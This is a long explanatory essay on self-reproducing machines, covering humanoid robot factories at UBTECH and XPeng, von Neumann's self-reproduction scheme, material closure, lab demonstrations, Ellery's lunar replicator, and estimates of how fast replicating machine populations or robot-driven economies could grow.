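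UBTECH describes the arrangement as robots building robots. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, the Cruzr robots mostly move materials rather than assemble other humanoids from start to finish, and people and more specialised machines do the precise work.

| Work | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Loading and unloading pallets, bringing parts to the line | Cruzr robots, working with people |
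| Moving robots and parts between the line and storage | Driverless vehicles and forklifts |
| Precision assembly | Specialised machines, robot arms and people |
| Tightening screws | People, with help from robot arms |
| Scheduling production and tracking parts | Software that UBTECH developed with Siemens |

Each robot needs more than 2,000 screws in many sizes, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. Building one robot every ten minutes would mean fastening more than three screws a second, wherever the work takes place. The number of screws alone may explain why people still work on the line and why the plant needs many workstations running in parallel.

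The two capacity figures are consistent. Building ten thousand robots at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 208 eight-hour shifts, so one shift a day would be enough to build them in a year. A line running day and night at this pace would produce more than 52,000 robots a year.

The ten minutes are the interval between finished robots, and each robot takes much longer to make. The final test alone lasts more than four hours, so at full speed at least 24 robots would have to be under test at once. The mother robot, by contrast, made small robots one at a time and completed all the work on each in about ten minutes.

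The figures are consistent, but they do not show that the factory has reached this speed. Sözcü points out that they are design targets, not a promise of continuous output, and Kiến Thức adds that actual production will depend on orders and costs. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. At its stated speed, the new line could build that number in about 154 hours. The company sold 16,123 humanoids in total, but most were smaller models. Sales of full-size robots would have to keep growing quickly for the plant to stay busy all year.

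Reports of the opening are based mainly on the company's announcement. They omit how many robots the factory has finished since 12 September, how many people work there and what share of the assembly those workers do. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much human labour the robots have replaced.

Like the ARE fabricator, which drew on a store of five kinds of unit, UBTECH's factory depends on parts from elsewhere. Sözcü notes that China's suppliers can provide the batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors. Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți* reports that UBTECH's vice-president, Pang Jianxin, has said mass production is inseparable from that supply chain.

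### XPeng's line for the IRON humanoid

XPeng, a Chinese electric car maker, opened a production line for its humanoid robot, IRON, in Guangzhou on 8 September 2026. The first robot went through automated final assembly and walked off the line. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the company's claim that machines carry out more than 80 per cent of the core manufacturing processes. This would be a large change, because humanoid robots have usually come from small workshops that do much of the assembly by hand.

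The percentage is hard to interpret because the announcement does not define "core process". A count of processes also does not show how long each one takes. People could do fewer than a fifth of the steps and still do most of the work, if those steps include slow jobs such as routing cables through a hand. Such jobs could be demanding on IRON because each hand has 21 separately controlled movements.

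XPeng has also released less information about production speed than UBTECH has. Xinhua's report gives no annual capacity or interval between robots. XPeng plans to begin mass production by the end of 2026 and deliveries to customers in 2027. The one robot at its launch ceremony is not evidence of production volume or of yield, the share of robots that come off the line in working order. techAU's *XPENG's IRON humanoid walks off a new production line* includes both in the hard part still ahead.

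The headline of Business Today's *Forget car factories* describes XPeng's plant as one "where robots make robots". This is true in the sense that production machinery assembles the humanoids. But XPeng plans to use the first IRON robots in its own shops and business parks to greet customers, guide visitors, carry small items and do inspections, not to build more IRON robots. UBTECH has a stronger claim to robots making robots, because its Cruzr robots work in a factory that produces Cruzr robots.

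### The five questions applied

The laboratories automated design on a tiny scale. The factories automate much of the building, but the designs come from people.

| System | Is design automated? | Is fabrication automated? | Does it reproduce itself? | Do offspring vary? | Does a person review each machine before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother robot | Yes | Yes, from ready-made cubes, with human help in the fifth run | No | Yes | The robots stayed in the laboratory |
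| Robot Baby Project | Yes | Not hands-free | Parents supply only the genotype | Yes | The child stayed in the habitat |
| ARE project | Yes | Yes, with ready-made units | No | Yes | The robots stayed in the laboratory |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | No | Partly | Not without people and outside suppliers | No | Unknown |
| XPeng, Guangzhou | No | Largely, by the company's account | No | No | Unknown |

UBTECH's line can switch between models, but engineers, not inheritance, determine how the models differ. A fault or improvement in one robot passes to the next only if engineers change the design.

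The laboratories had no formal human review because they released nothing. The mother robot's fifth run came close, since a person inspected each robot and could disable its motors, but the purpose was to protect the motors from damage. At Liuzhou, every robot goes through the four-hour test and has its exterior inspected in a brightly lit tunnel. Reports of the opening do not say whether a person or a program decides that a robot has passed.

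## What a machine needs in order to reproduce itself

Neither the mother robot nor UBTECH's factory can make a copy of itself. To reproduce, a machine needs complete instructions for building its own kind, a way to pass them on, and a supply of everything the instructions require. John von Neumann solved the instruction problem in theory in the late 1940s. The supply problem is still unsolved, and in the physical demonstrations described below, people provided most or all of the difficult parts.

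### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann had noticed that manufactured objects generally do not produce anything as complex as themselves, whereas living things do. He wanted to know whether an ordinary mechanism could manage it without any special life force. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, describe his thought experiment, in which a robot sits on a pond with all the components it needs floating around it. The robot has four parts:

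- The constructor (A) follows a description of any machine and builds that machine from the components in the pond.
- The copier (B) duplicates any description without carrying it out.
- The controller (C) switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order.
- The description (D) specifies how to build A, B and C.

The controller first runs the constructor, which follows D and builds a new A, B and C. At this point the offspring has no description, so it could not reproduce. The controller then runs the copier, which duplicates D, and places the duplicate inside the offspring:

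A + B + C + D → (A + B + C + D) + (A + B + C + D)

The description covers A, B and C but not D. A workshop might similarly have a 1,000-page manual for building an identical workshop. If the manual also had to describe its own pages, it would need extra pages, then more pages to describe those, and so on without end. A photocopier solves this problem by duplicating the pages regardless of what they mean, while the builders follow them as instructions. One line at the end, "copy this manual and leave the copy in the new workshop", is enough for a manual of any length.

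Living cells also use their instructions in two ways. Ribosomes, which make proteins, carry out instructions from DNA, and separate molecules copy the DNA. Von Neumann worked out this division before researchers discovered the structure of DNA in 1953.

The description can include other equipment too. If D also specifies a road roller, the constructor will build one along with each copy.

Sayama and Nehaniv note that von Neumann also considered a second method, in which a machine examines its own body and builds a matching one as it goes. A device that scanned itself in three dimensions and printed the result would work this way. Such a machine needs no separate description of itself, so it avoids the regress. However, it would have to examine every part of itself, including the inside of its running computer, and it might copy any wear or damage.

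Copying alone is too weak a test for self-reproduction, because a growing crystal also repeats its own pattern. Sayama and Nehaniv treat crystals as trivial cases, since the pattern spreads through the physics of the surroundings and no distinct individual produces another. Von Neumann's robot also depends on its surroundings, which supply it with finished components. A real machine would have those components only if someone provided them.

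### Closure

In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called everything a self-reproducing machine needs from outside its *Rahmen*, or frame. The frame could include raw materials, energy, information, tools and finished parts. A machine that can work with a simpler frame is more autonomous. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, Zuse wanted to standardise parts so that the frame could supply fewer kinds, and to leave the control system outside the machine at first. He began building an automatic assembly machine, the SRS72, but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

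Closure is the share of its needs that a self-reproducing system supplies for itself. It has four aspects:

- Materials: the system finds, extracts and refines every substance it uses.
- Parts: it makes every component, including the components of the tools that make components.
- Energy: it collects enough power to do all this work.
- Instructions: it holds a complete description of itself and directs production without people or outside computers.

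*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) groups materials and parts together as matter closure. Ellery argues that each additional part or material makes closure exponentially harder. A new material needs a new process, the process needs a machine, and the system must also make that machine's parts. A designer who wants high closure therefore tries to use few materials and to use the same parts for many purposes, even if specialised ones would perform better.

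### A worked example of 95 per cent closure

Engineers often measure closure by mass, which can be misleading. For example, a hypothetical 10-tonne machine on the Moon might make copies of itself from local rock, apart from some imported parts.

| Part | Mass in each machine (kg) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, panels and housings | 7,000 | Made locally |
| Motors, gears and wiring | 2,500 | Made locally |
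| Bearings, seals and instruments | 480 | Imported |
| Computer chips | 20 | Imported |

The machine makes 9,500 of its 10,000 kilograms, so its closure by mass is 95 per cent. Now suppose it arrives with a store of 4,800 kilograms of bearings, seals and instruments and 100 kilograms of chips. The scarcest part determines how many copies it can make:

copies = the smaller of 4,800 ÷ 480 and 100 ÷ 20 = the smaller of 10 and 5 = 5

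Production stops after the fifth copy because the chips have run out and a machine cannot run without them, although there is still plenty of rock and half the bearings remain. If engineers later found a way to make the bearings, seals and instruments on the Moon, closure by mass would rise to 99.8 per cent, but the machine could still make only five copies.

Closure by mass is a good measure of how much freight a system saves. In this example, the system needs only 2.5 tonnes of imports to produce 50 tonnes of machinery, a saving that would be very valuable on the Moon. But closure by mass is a poor measure of independence, because even a tiny part can be essential. Making the chips locally would require a chip factory with its own pure chemicals, optics and precision machines, and the system would then have to reproduce that factory too.

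Designers of self-reproducing machines have usually accepted some imported parts. According to Ellery, the original plan for a self-reproducing lunar factory, which NASA studied in 1980, was to import about 10 per cent of the parts, including electronics, motors, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call such parts "vitamins", because the system needs them but cannot make them.

Dependence on vitamins, the parts a machine cannot make for itself, also limits the danger. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, Hod Lipson, who worked on GOLEM and Molecubes, says that robots that need people to make their parts cannot multiply out of control. He adds that future robots might make parts from materials that other robots have collected, which would remove this protection.

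### What physical demonstrations were given

The Molecubes experiment provided something close to von Neumann's pond. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot built from cubes that could swivel along a diagonal and grip one another with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second tower of four in about two and a half minutes. Each cube came with its motor, magnets and electronics already installed. People put the cubes at fixed feeding points, and the surface under the robot supplied the power.

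Amira Abdel-Rahman's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has worked on robots that crawl like inchworms over a lattice of magnetic blocks and can join parts into more robots. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* explains that a parent cannot build its offspring lying flat and then lift it, because of how the magnets connect. The parent has to build outwards from a control block and a gripper that can anchor to the lattice, so that the finished robot is free to move. A computer program calculates how many robots a job needs and assigns the work, but Science News Explores reports that people must make all the parts beforehand.

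The RepRap is a 3D printer that researchers designed to print parts for other RepRaps, but it does not assemble those parts. Ellery reports that it can print many of its own plastic parts but not its steel rods, bolts, bearings, belts, wiring, motors, microcontrollers or motor control boards. People buy the parts it cannot print and put together a working RepRap. The original printer supplies mainly brackets and connectors.

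Some recent robots grow by absorbing parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots made of 28-centimetre rods called Truss Links. Each link had a motorised extension, magnets at both ends, and its own batteries and electronics, and its materials cost more than $200. In the main experiment, six links joined into a flat shape, crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle to form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which increased its speed down a slope by about two-thirds.

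A person at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment. Folding them into a tetrahedron was so difficult that the team made 37 attempts while adjusting the surroundings and learning the controls. To test whether the shapes could form by chance, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random motor commands. The flat shape appeared in 44.3 per cent of runs, but no tetrahedron formed. They argue that longer or more runs would eventually produce one, which is plausible but untested.

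One of their experiments, published in a journal in 2025, came closer to reproduction. A seven-link robot on a raised platform reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of links so that they could close into a new tetrahedron. After the team's last change to the set-up, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The new tetrahedron had only six links, without the helper's walking stick, so it was not yet the same kind of robot. An earlier test had shown that a tetrahedron could pick up the missing link, but the team did not combine the two stages into a full cycle from parent to equivalent offspring.

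*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman et al., 2021) describes small clusters of living frog cells that reproduced by gathering loose frog cells in a dish. The clusters swam using tiny beating hairs and pushed the loose cells into piles. The cells in each pile stuck together, and within about five days the larger piles grew hairs and began swimming too. Round clusters usually stopped reproducing after one or two generations. C-shaped clusters, designed with an evolutionary algorithm, gathered larger piles and reproduced for up to four generations.

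Earlier in 2021, Gershenson and Čejková had written that these clusters, known as xenobots, could neither reproduce nor evolve. The experiment showed that they could reproduce, but not that they could evolve, because the offspring were round and did not inherit the C shape. Researchers also supplied all the loose cells, which came from frog embryos.

Biologists have disputed whether the clusters are machines. In *Biological Robots*, Douglas Blackiston, one of their makers, discusses the criticism that they are simply a piece of embryonic tissue that developmental biologists already know as an animal cap. He accepts that this has merit but considers it too narrow. For closure, the dispute matters less than the fact that the cells already contained the molecular machinery and stored food that kept them alive. The experiment therefore demonstrates a way of assembling living parts but leaves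 open how an engineered machine could make comparable ones.

| System | What joined the parts | Where the parts came from | Energy | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecubes | The parent robot | People supplied finished cubes | Powered surface | People wrote the program |
| MIT robots | The parent robot | People supplied finished blocks and joints | Ready-made power units | People wrote the program |
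| RepRap | People | Printer made plastic parts; people supplied the rest | Outside electricity | People supplied the design files |
| Frog-cell clusters | Moving clusters, then the cells' own stickiness | People supplied loose cells | Food stored in the cells | Frog DNA, but no plan for the cluster |
| Truss Links | The links, sometimes with another robot's help | People supplied finished links | Batteries | A person controlled the links |
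| UBTECH's factory | Machines and people | Outside suppliers | Outside electricity | People designed the robots and the factory |

If UBTECH's suppliers stopped delivering batteries, motors and electronics, the robots on its line could not make replacements. A national economy might have much higher closure than any one factory because it also contains the suppliers, but the system would then include the people who work in it.

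Ellery argues that the experiments with prefabricated modules show self-assembly, not self-replication. The Molecubes robot does qualify if self-reproduction simply means making another working machine of the same kind. Zuse's idea of a frame makes this disagreement less important because it treats independence as a matter of degree. Molecubes relied heavily on its frame, which supplied the prefabricated modules. The experiment showed that one robot can assemble another, but a machine that started from rock would first have to mine and refine its materials and manufacture every part.

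### Ellery's lunar machine

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is working on a machine that would build copies of itself from lunar rock. He aims for a mass of about 10 tonnes, compared with 100 tonnes for the original NASA factory, and would save mass by using the same few technologies for many jobs. He argues that most machines consist of motors, structures and control circuits, so a system that can make motors and circuits from local materials can make the mining machines, printers and robot arms needed for its next copy.

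The design follows von Neumann's scheme. 3D printers and robot arms act as the constructor, and magnetic memory holds the description. Ellery proposes copying that description from one memory to another by magnetic induction, without interpreting it, so the memory system would also be the copier. Circuits that imitate simple networks of nerve cells would control the machines.

The Moon has plenty of iron, aluminium, silicon and oxygen, though mostly bound in minerals. Ellery's plan uses concentrated sunlight to drive off useful gases, acid to separate some minerals, and an electrical process in molten calcium chloride at about 950 °C to turn metal oxides into metals. Tungsten, nickel and cobalt would come from meteorite deposits. Carbon for plastics is scarce, so the system would have to recycle it. Sodium and chlorine are also too scarce, so they would come from Earth as ordinary salt. The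 processes recycle the salt, but new machines would need more, so people could limit reproduction by withholding it.

Energy seems less of an obstacle than parts. Ellery estimates that extracting a kilogram of aluminium takes 350 megajoules of heat, so a one-megawatt heat source could supply enough for ten tonnes in about 40 days. He says that each megawatt of electricity requires a lens measuring 27 by 27 metres, but this appears too small. Sunlight at the Moon carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so such a lens would collect about one megawatt of heat and, at the 15 per cent conversion efficiency he mentions, yield only about 150 kilowatts of electricity.

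Computing is much harder, because the machine cannot make modern chips. Ellery and Eiben chose vacuum tubes, which early electronic computers used as switches. A tube needs only a tungsten electrode that gives off electrons, nickel electrodes to control and collect them, and an airless glass or ceramic case. A simple circuit called a NOT gate requires one tube, while AND and OR gates require two each. The 8051, a modest microcontroller, has about 2,200 gates and would need up to 4,400 tubes. Ellery and Eiben estimate that a modern computer has about 500 million gates.

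They would avoid conventional processors by building small neural networks directly as circuits, with the strength of each connection fixed in advance. They argue that the size of a neural network grows only with the logarithm of a task's complexity, whereas a digital circuit grows exponentially. Their test circuit of two artificial neurons steered a desktop robot around obstacles. They cite a nematode worm with 302 neurons as a possible guide to the smallest useful network. Running a mine and a refinery may take far more neurons, so it is too early to say whether the approach solves the computing problem.

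Memory would also be bulky. Magnetic-core memory, which the Apollo spacecraft used, stores each bit in the direction of magnetisation of a small ferrite ring. In the late 1960s, it held about one megabit per cubic metre. The NASA factory design called for about 300 gigabits, which would take up 300,000 cubic metres at that density, equal to a cube 67 metres on each side. A simpler machine would need less memory, but every extra type of part would still lengthen the description and require more rings.

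Progress on the components has been uneven. The motor results here date from 2020, and the results for tubes and control circuits from 2019.

| Component | Planned lunar materials | What Ellery's group had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Motor core | Iron or silicon steel particles in silicone plastic | Printed the core, using plastic derived from corn |
| Motor magnets | Ferrite or an aluminium, nickel and cobalt alloy | Tested a motor with printed neodymium magnets from a US laboratory |
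| Motor coils | Aluminium wire | Copper-filled plastic melted at working currents; etched copper foil worked in a flat motor |
| Vacuum tubes | Tungsten, nickel, and glass or ceramic | No working printed tube |
| Control circuit | Neural network made from vacuum tubes | Two-neuron circuit on a small robot, without printed tubes |
| Memory | Ferrite rings and wire | Proposed, based on established technology |

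The group had made useful parts of a motor but not a fully printed one, and assembly still involved manual work. Several successful tests also used materials that the lunar system would have to replace. A complete motor would be a significant advance, but the machine would still need to make its tubes, memory, printers and refining equipment, and then produce a working copy of the whole set.

The 2026 electronics projects, JARVIS and Design Conductor, both still depend on conventional factories for components or chips, so they do not fill these gaps. Better design software helps with the instructions but does little for material closure.

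### Why software is easier to copy

A computer program can reproduce with almost no closure because the computer provides nearly everything. The memory that will hold the copy already exists, has power and consists of identical cells. Copying the program only changes the states of those cells, while a physical machine must obtain matter and shape it into parts that fit. A program is also its own description, so the computer can execute and copy the same code without building a separate body from it.

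Errors are also easier to control in software than in physical machines. A digital memory cell holds either a zero or a one, so small electrical disturbances usually have no effect, and checks can detect those that do. Physical parts vary continuously, and Wyder and colleagues found that slightly rotated motor shafts, rough edges and uneven friction affected their robots even though the links were all built to the same design.

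Software has been able to reproduce itself for decades. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray developed in the early 1990s, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Some became parasites that could copy themselves only by using their neighbours' copying code. *More Recent Developments* also describes the worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988, which spread across the internet and caused widespread damage. The worm did not have to build any hardware, because people had already built and connected the computers it infected.

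Even in software, reproduction is much slower when the machine must build its copy piece by piece. Von Neumann designed a version of his scheme for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to simple rules. In 1995, Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation, using slightly different rules. The machine's body occupied 6,329 cells and its description another 145,315. Making one copy required about 63 billion steps, which would have taken two years at 1,000 steps per second. A faster simulation method later reduced the time to a few minutes on a desktop computer.

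## How fast a self-reproducing population can grow

If nothing gets in the way, a population of self-reproducing machines grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every generation.

### The growth formula

Suppose one machine makes r working copies of itself and then carries on working. There are now 1 + r machines. If each of them also makes r copies, the population multiplies by 1 + r again. After m generations without losses, the population P is:

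P = (1 + r)<sup>m</sup>

If each machine makes two copies per generation, the population grows from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and so on. After 13 generations it reaches 3<sup>13</sup>, or 1,594,323. Ellery (2022) uses this formula in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* for his figure of 1.5 million machines.

The same paper gives 424 billion machines after 24 generations, enough to explore the Galaxy, but the formula gives about 282 billion. The larger figure matches a running sum of the population after every generation (3 + 9 + 27 and so on), a method Ellery and Eiben had used in 2019. That sum counts surviving parents more than once. The three machines present after the first generation are among the nine present after the second, so the total is nine, not 12. The mistake inflates the result by half, which is less than the effect of one extra generation.

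Ellery calculates that a population making one copy per generation would need 20 or 21 generations to reach 1.5 million, compared with 13 for two copies. But the two-copy population would take longer if each machine built its copies one after the other, because each generation would last twice as long. Its 13 generations would take 26 build times, while the one-copy population would pass 1.6 million within 21. The one-copy population grows faster because each copy starts reproducing as soon as it is finished.

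### From generations to years

Nobody knows how long a machine that starts from rock would take to copy itself, so the table uses three assumed times, with two copies per generation. The last column shows when copies of a 10-tonne machine, the size Ellery is aiming for, would together weigh more than the Moon.

| Time to make two copies | 1.6 million machines | Heavier than the Moon |
|---|---|---|
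| One month | 13 months | 3 years 4 months |
| One year | 13 years | 40 years |
| Five years | 65 years | 200 years |

The Moon's mass limits how many machines can be made from lunar rock, so exponential growth must eventually end, whatever the build time. The one-month assumption is also optimistic. At Ellery's rate of ten tonnes of aluminium in about 40 days with a one-megawatt heat source, a machine would need about 80 days just to produce the metal for two copies, if they were mostly aluminium.

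### What slows growth down

Breakdowns slow growth, but it can still be exponential. If a share s of the machines survives each generation, the population multiplies by s(1 + r) instead of 1 + r. If each machine makes two copies per generation and a quarter of all machines fail, the population multiplies by 2.25 and reaches about 38,000 after 13 generations, instead of 1.6 million. At this copying rate, growth stops only if at least two-thirds of the machines fail in every generation.

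Crowding slows growth because machines in the middle of a mined-out area have no fresh ore, so only those near the edge can reproduce. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the occupied area grows with the square of time, so doubling the time gives only four times as many machines. Freitas (2000) points out in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that such growth is slower than exponential. Vehicles could carry ore to the machines in the middle, but the journeys would get longer as the area expanded. Ellery and Eiben warn that central supply depots would become traffic bottlenecks.

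The speed of reproduction depends on the composition of the ore as well as the amount. Freitas compared the elements in proposed microscopic robots with those in living matter and the Earth's crust. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to the robots' needs, and collecting enough of it could make reproduction up to 41 times slower. A designer could reduce the delay by choosing materials that contain less sulphur.

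Energy sets another limit. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, examines it in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to repay the energy spent on it. A growing population of such panels could not double in less than about seven days, even if everything else were free. (The minimum is the payback time multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.)

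Binder estimates a payback time of about 1.6 years for today's solar power, counting the industries that supply it, which implies a doubling time of at least 1.1 years. He argues that a stripped-down system could double in ten days to a month. Its panels would last only one year and use a type of cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. His calculation covers energy supply, and he accepts that robots and computer chips might take longer to multiply.

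### One part in limited supply

If the machines depend on a fixed stock of imported parts, their population stops growing when the stock runs out. With a steady supply, growth continues but is linear, so the population gains the same number of machines each year instead of multiplying.

Suppose a population starts with one machine, each machine makes two copies a year, and each copy needs a set of chips from Earth. The chip factory makes sets only to order, up to 1,000 a year. This limit does not slow growth for the first six years, because the machines need fewer than 1,000 sets a year. In the seventh year, 729 machines need 1,458 sets but get only 1,000.

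| Year | Machines with unlimited chips | Machines with 1,000 sets a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 | 729 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 1,729 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 2,729 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4,729 |
| 13 | 1,594,323 | 7,729 |

By year 13, most of the machines are idle for lack of chips, unless they can do other work. If each machine also wears out after ten years, the population eventually levels off at 10,000, because machines then wear out as fast as new ones are built.

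The supply of reducers, gearboxes that allow a small, fast motor to move a heavy limb, similarly limits how many humanoid robots can be built on Earth. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about three million of the first type and two million of the second each year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry uses any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids produced in 2025. But reducers do not need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase their production 10 to 30 times by 2030.

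### Freitas's calculation of waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. At present this heat has a negligible effect on the climate compared with carbon emissions. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes a 1960s calculation by the climate scientist Mikhail Budyko that, if energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, the heat from it would be comparable to sunlight in less than 200 years. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the sunlight reaching Earth at about 14,600 times human energy use in 1998. Energy use would have to double 14 times to reach that level, which would take 14 years if it doubled every year.

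In 2000, Freitas applied the same reasoning to "grey goo", an extreme hypothetical scenario in which microscopic robots consume living matter and use its carbon to make more robots. He estimated that the simplest such robot would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited their growth, the descendants of a single robot could convert all the carbon in living things in just over two hours.

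He then worked out how much heat the conversion would release:

1. Living matter on Earth weighs about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms.
2. Turning it into robots would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, an estimate that Freitas took from the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. The total is 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules.
3. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, Earth balances incoming sunlight at 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin, which is 4 °C warmer, it radiates about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more.
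4. The robots could therefore release 10<sup>16</sup> watts without pushing the temperature any higher. At that rate, the conversion takes 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 20 months.

Freitas's table lists this as the length of the final doubling, although the energy he used is enough for the whole conversion. He repeated the calculation for other temperatures and for robots that waste much less energy.

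| Highest average temperature | Time at 100 MJ per kg | Time at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C warmer) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 °C warmer) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The 4 °C rise is a limit rather than a prediction. Freitas chose it because he thought a change of about that size would be noticed immediately. Faster robots would finish sooner and make the planet hotter. Ellery's 2022 summary omits that this was a chosen limit and reports only that runaway replication would warm the Earth by at least 4 °C within two years.

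If the temperature limit were 300 kelvin, heat would start to slow the robots after they had converted about 0.001 per cent of living matter, some 17 doublings before they had converted all of it. Their total heat output could not rise after that, so growth would be linear, as it is when chips are the limit. Each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Freitas knew of no design that could work with 0.1 megajoules, and he argued that early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than living cells. Plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. His model also leaves out greenhouse gases, which would make the warming worse.

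Peter McCluskey's more serious objection is that the robots could destroy living things without fully converting them. They might turn a tenth of the material into new robots and store the rest, which would let them spread about ten times faster for the same heat output. The 20-month estimate is therefore for complete conversion, and the damage could come much earlier.

### How fast robot production on Earth could double

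Estimates for full-size robots treat the whole economy, including its mines, power stations and factories, as what reproduces. Doubling every year corresponds to r = 1 and a generation of one year. At that rate, the number of robots would grow by a factor of about 1,000 in ten years.

Actual growth in robot production varies greatly by type. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. They estimate that humanoid production is doubling every six months and arm production every eight years. They distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from almost nothing and many buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They consider what would happen if a breakthrough at the end of 2027 made humanoids useful for most manual work, with people still running the factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best,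 and usually more than two years in Western countries. They conclude that in this scenario, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) made two estimates of what would happen if robots did the work themselves. They assumed that AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that manufacturing technology was otherwise the same as today's.

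The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note misprints both as billions). If all that value went into new factories, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

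The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the speed would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would cover its cost in five months. But a population that doubled every five months would also need new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this and for cheaper AI labour in construction, and again estimate a doubling time of about a year. Their appendix gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

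*The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth will speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with doublings eventually taking days or weeks. The prediction is based partly on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible rate. But machines may also grow more slowly than the comparison suggests, because rats and flies eat food that other organisms have made, while an industrial economy has to produce its own steel and chips.

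In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand, applying it to US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumed that robots and computers replace all human labour, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Output then doubles about once a year. If people instead consume half of it, doubling takes 20 months.

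These rates apply to an economy already organised around making machines. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods, so Binder expects the first doubling to take several years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, he finds that poorer metal ores would barely slow growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a tighter constraint, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at current costs.

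Some readers of Binder's series doubted that chip production could double every year, because chip factories are so complex. He replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment the economy would need, and that the industry could make up for long construction times by starting more factories at once. He added that he had not studied chips in detail. Chips could still limit growth even if they are a small share of the cost, since the 20 kilograms of chips in the earlier 10-tonne machine were enough to stop its reproduction. Binder's model assumes that spending more on chip factories yields proportionately more chips, which is the point in dispute.

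Binder has a better answer to the objection that some jobs will always need people. If robots could do 19 out of 20 tasks, the workers they replaced could move to the remaining one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But that growth requires robots that can do those 19 tasks, and even UBTECH's factory needs people for precision assembly.

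## How machines can change from one generation to the next

Calculations of population growth usually treat every machine as identical to its parent. If copies can differ, a machine that people have tested and approved may have descendants that behave differently. The differences could come from errors in copying the instructions, deliberate variation with selection, or redesign by an intelligent program.

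### Three routes to change

A copying error happens when a machine gets a symbol wrong while duplicating its description. Nothing steers the error towards an improvement, so it is much more likely to have no effect or to break something than to help.

The evolutionary algorithms that designed the mother robot's children work by deliberate variation. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) propose moving the whole process out of the computer, so that physical machines reproduce, compete and die. People could then send robots to another planet with only a rough initial design and let the population adapt to the conditions there. The test that selects parents steers the changes, but progress takes many generations. Eiben and colleagues think that months of waiting would be acceptable on Mars, but that tiny medical robots would have to adapt to a patient's body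 within hours.

An intelligent program can work out why a machine performed badly and change the design accordingly. JARVIS did this on a small scale when it used measurements from its first circuit board to draw a better one. A single revision can alter many parts at once, without producing hundreds of failed offspring. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, an essay on an online forum, points out that software revisions can also spread to existing machines without waiting for a new generation of hardware.

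| Route | Speed | Direction | Ease of detection |
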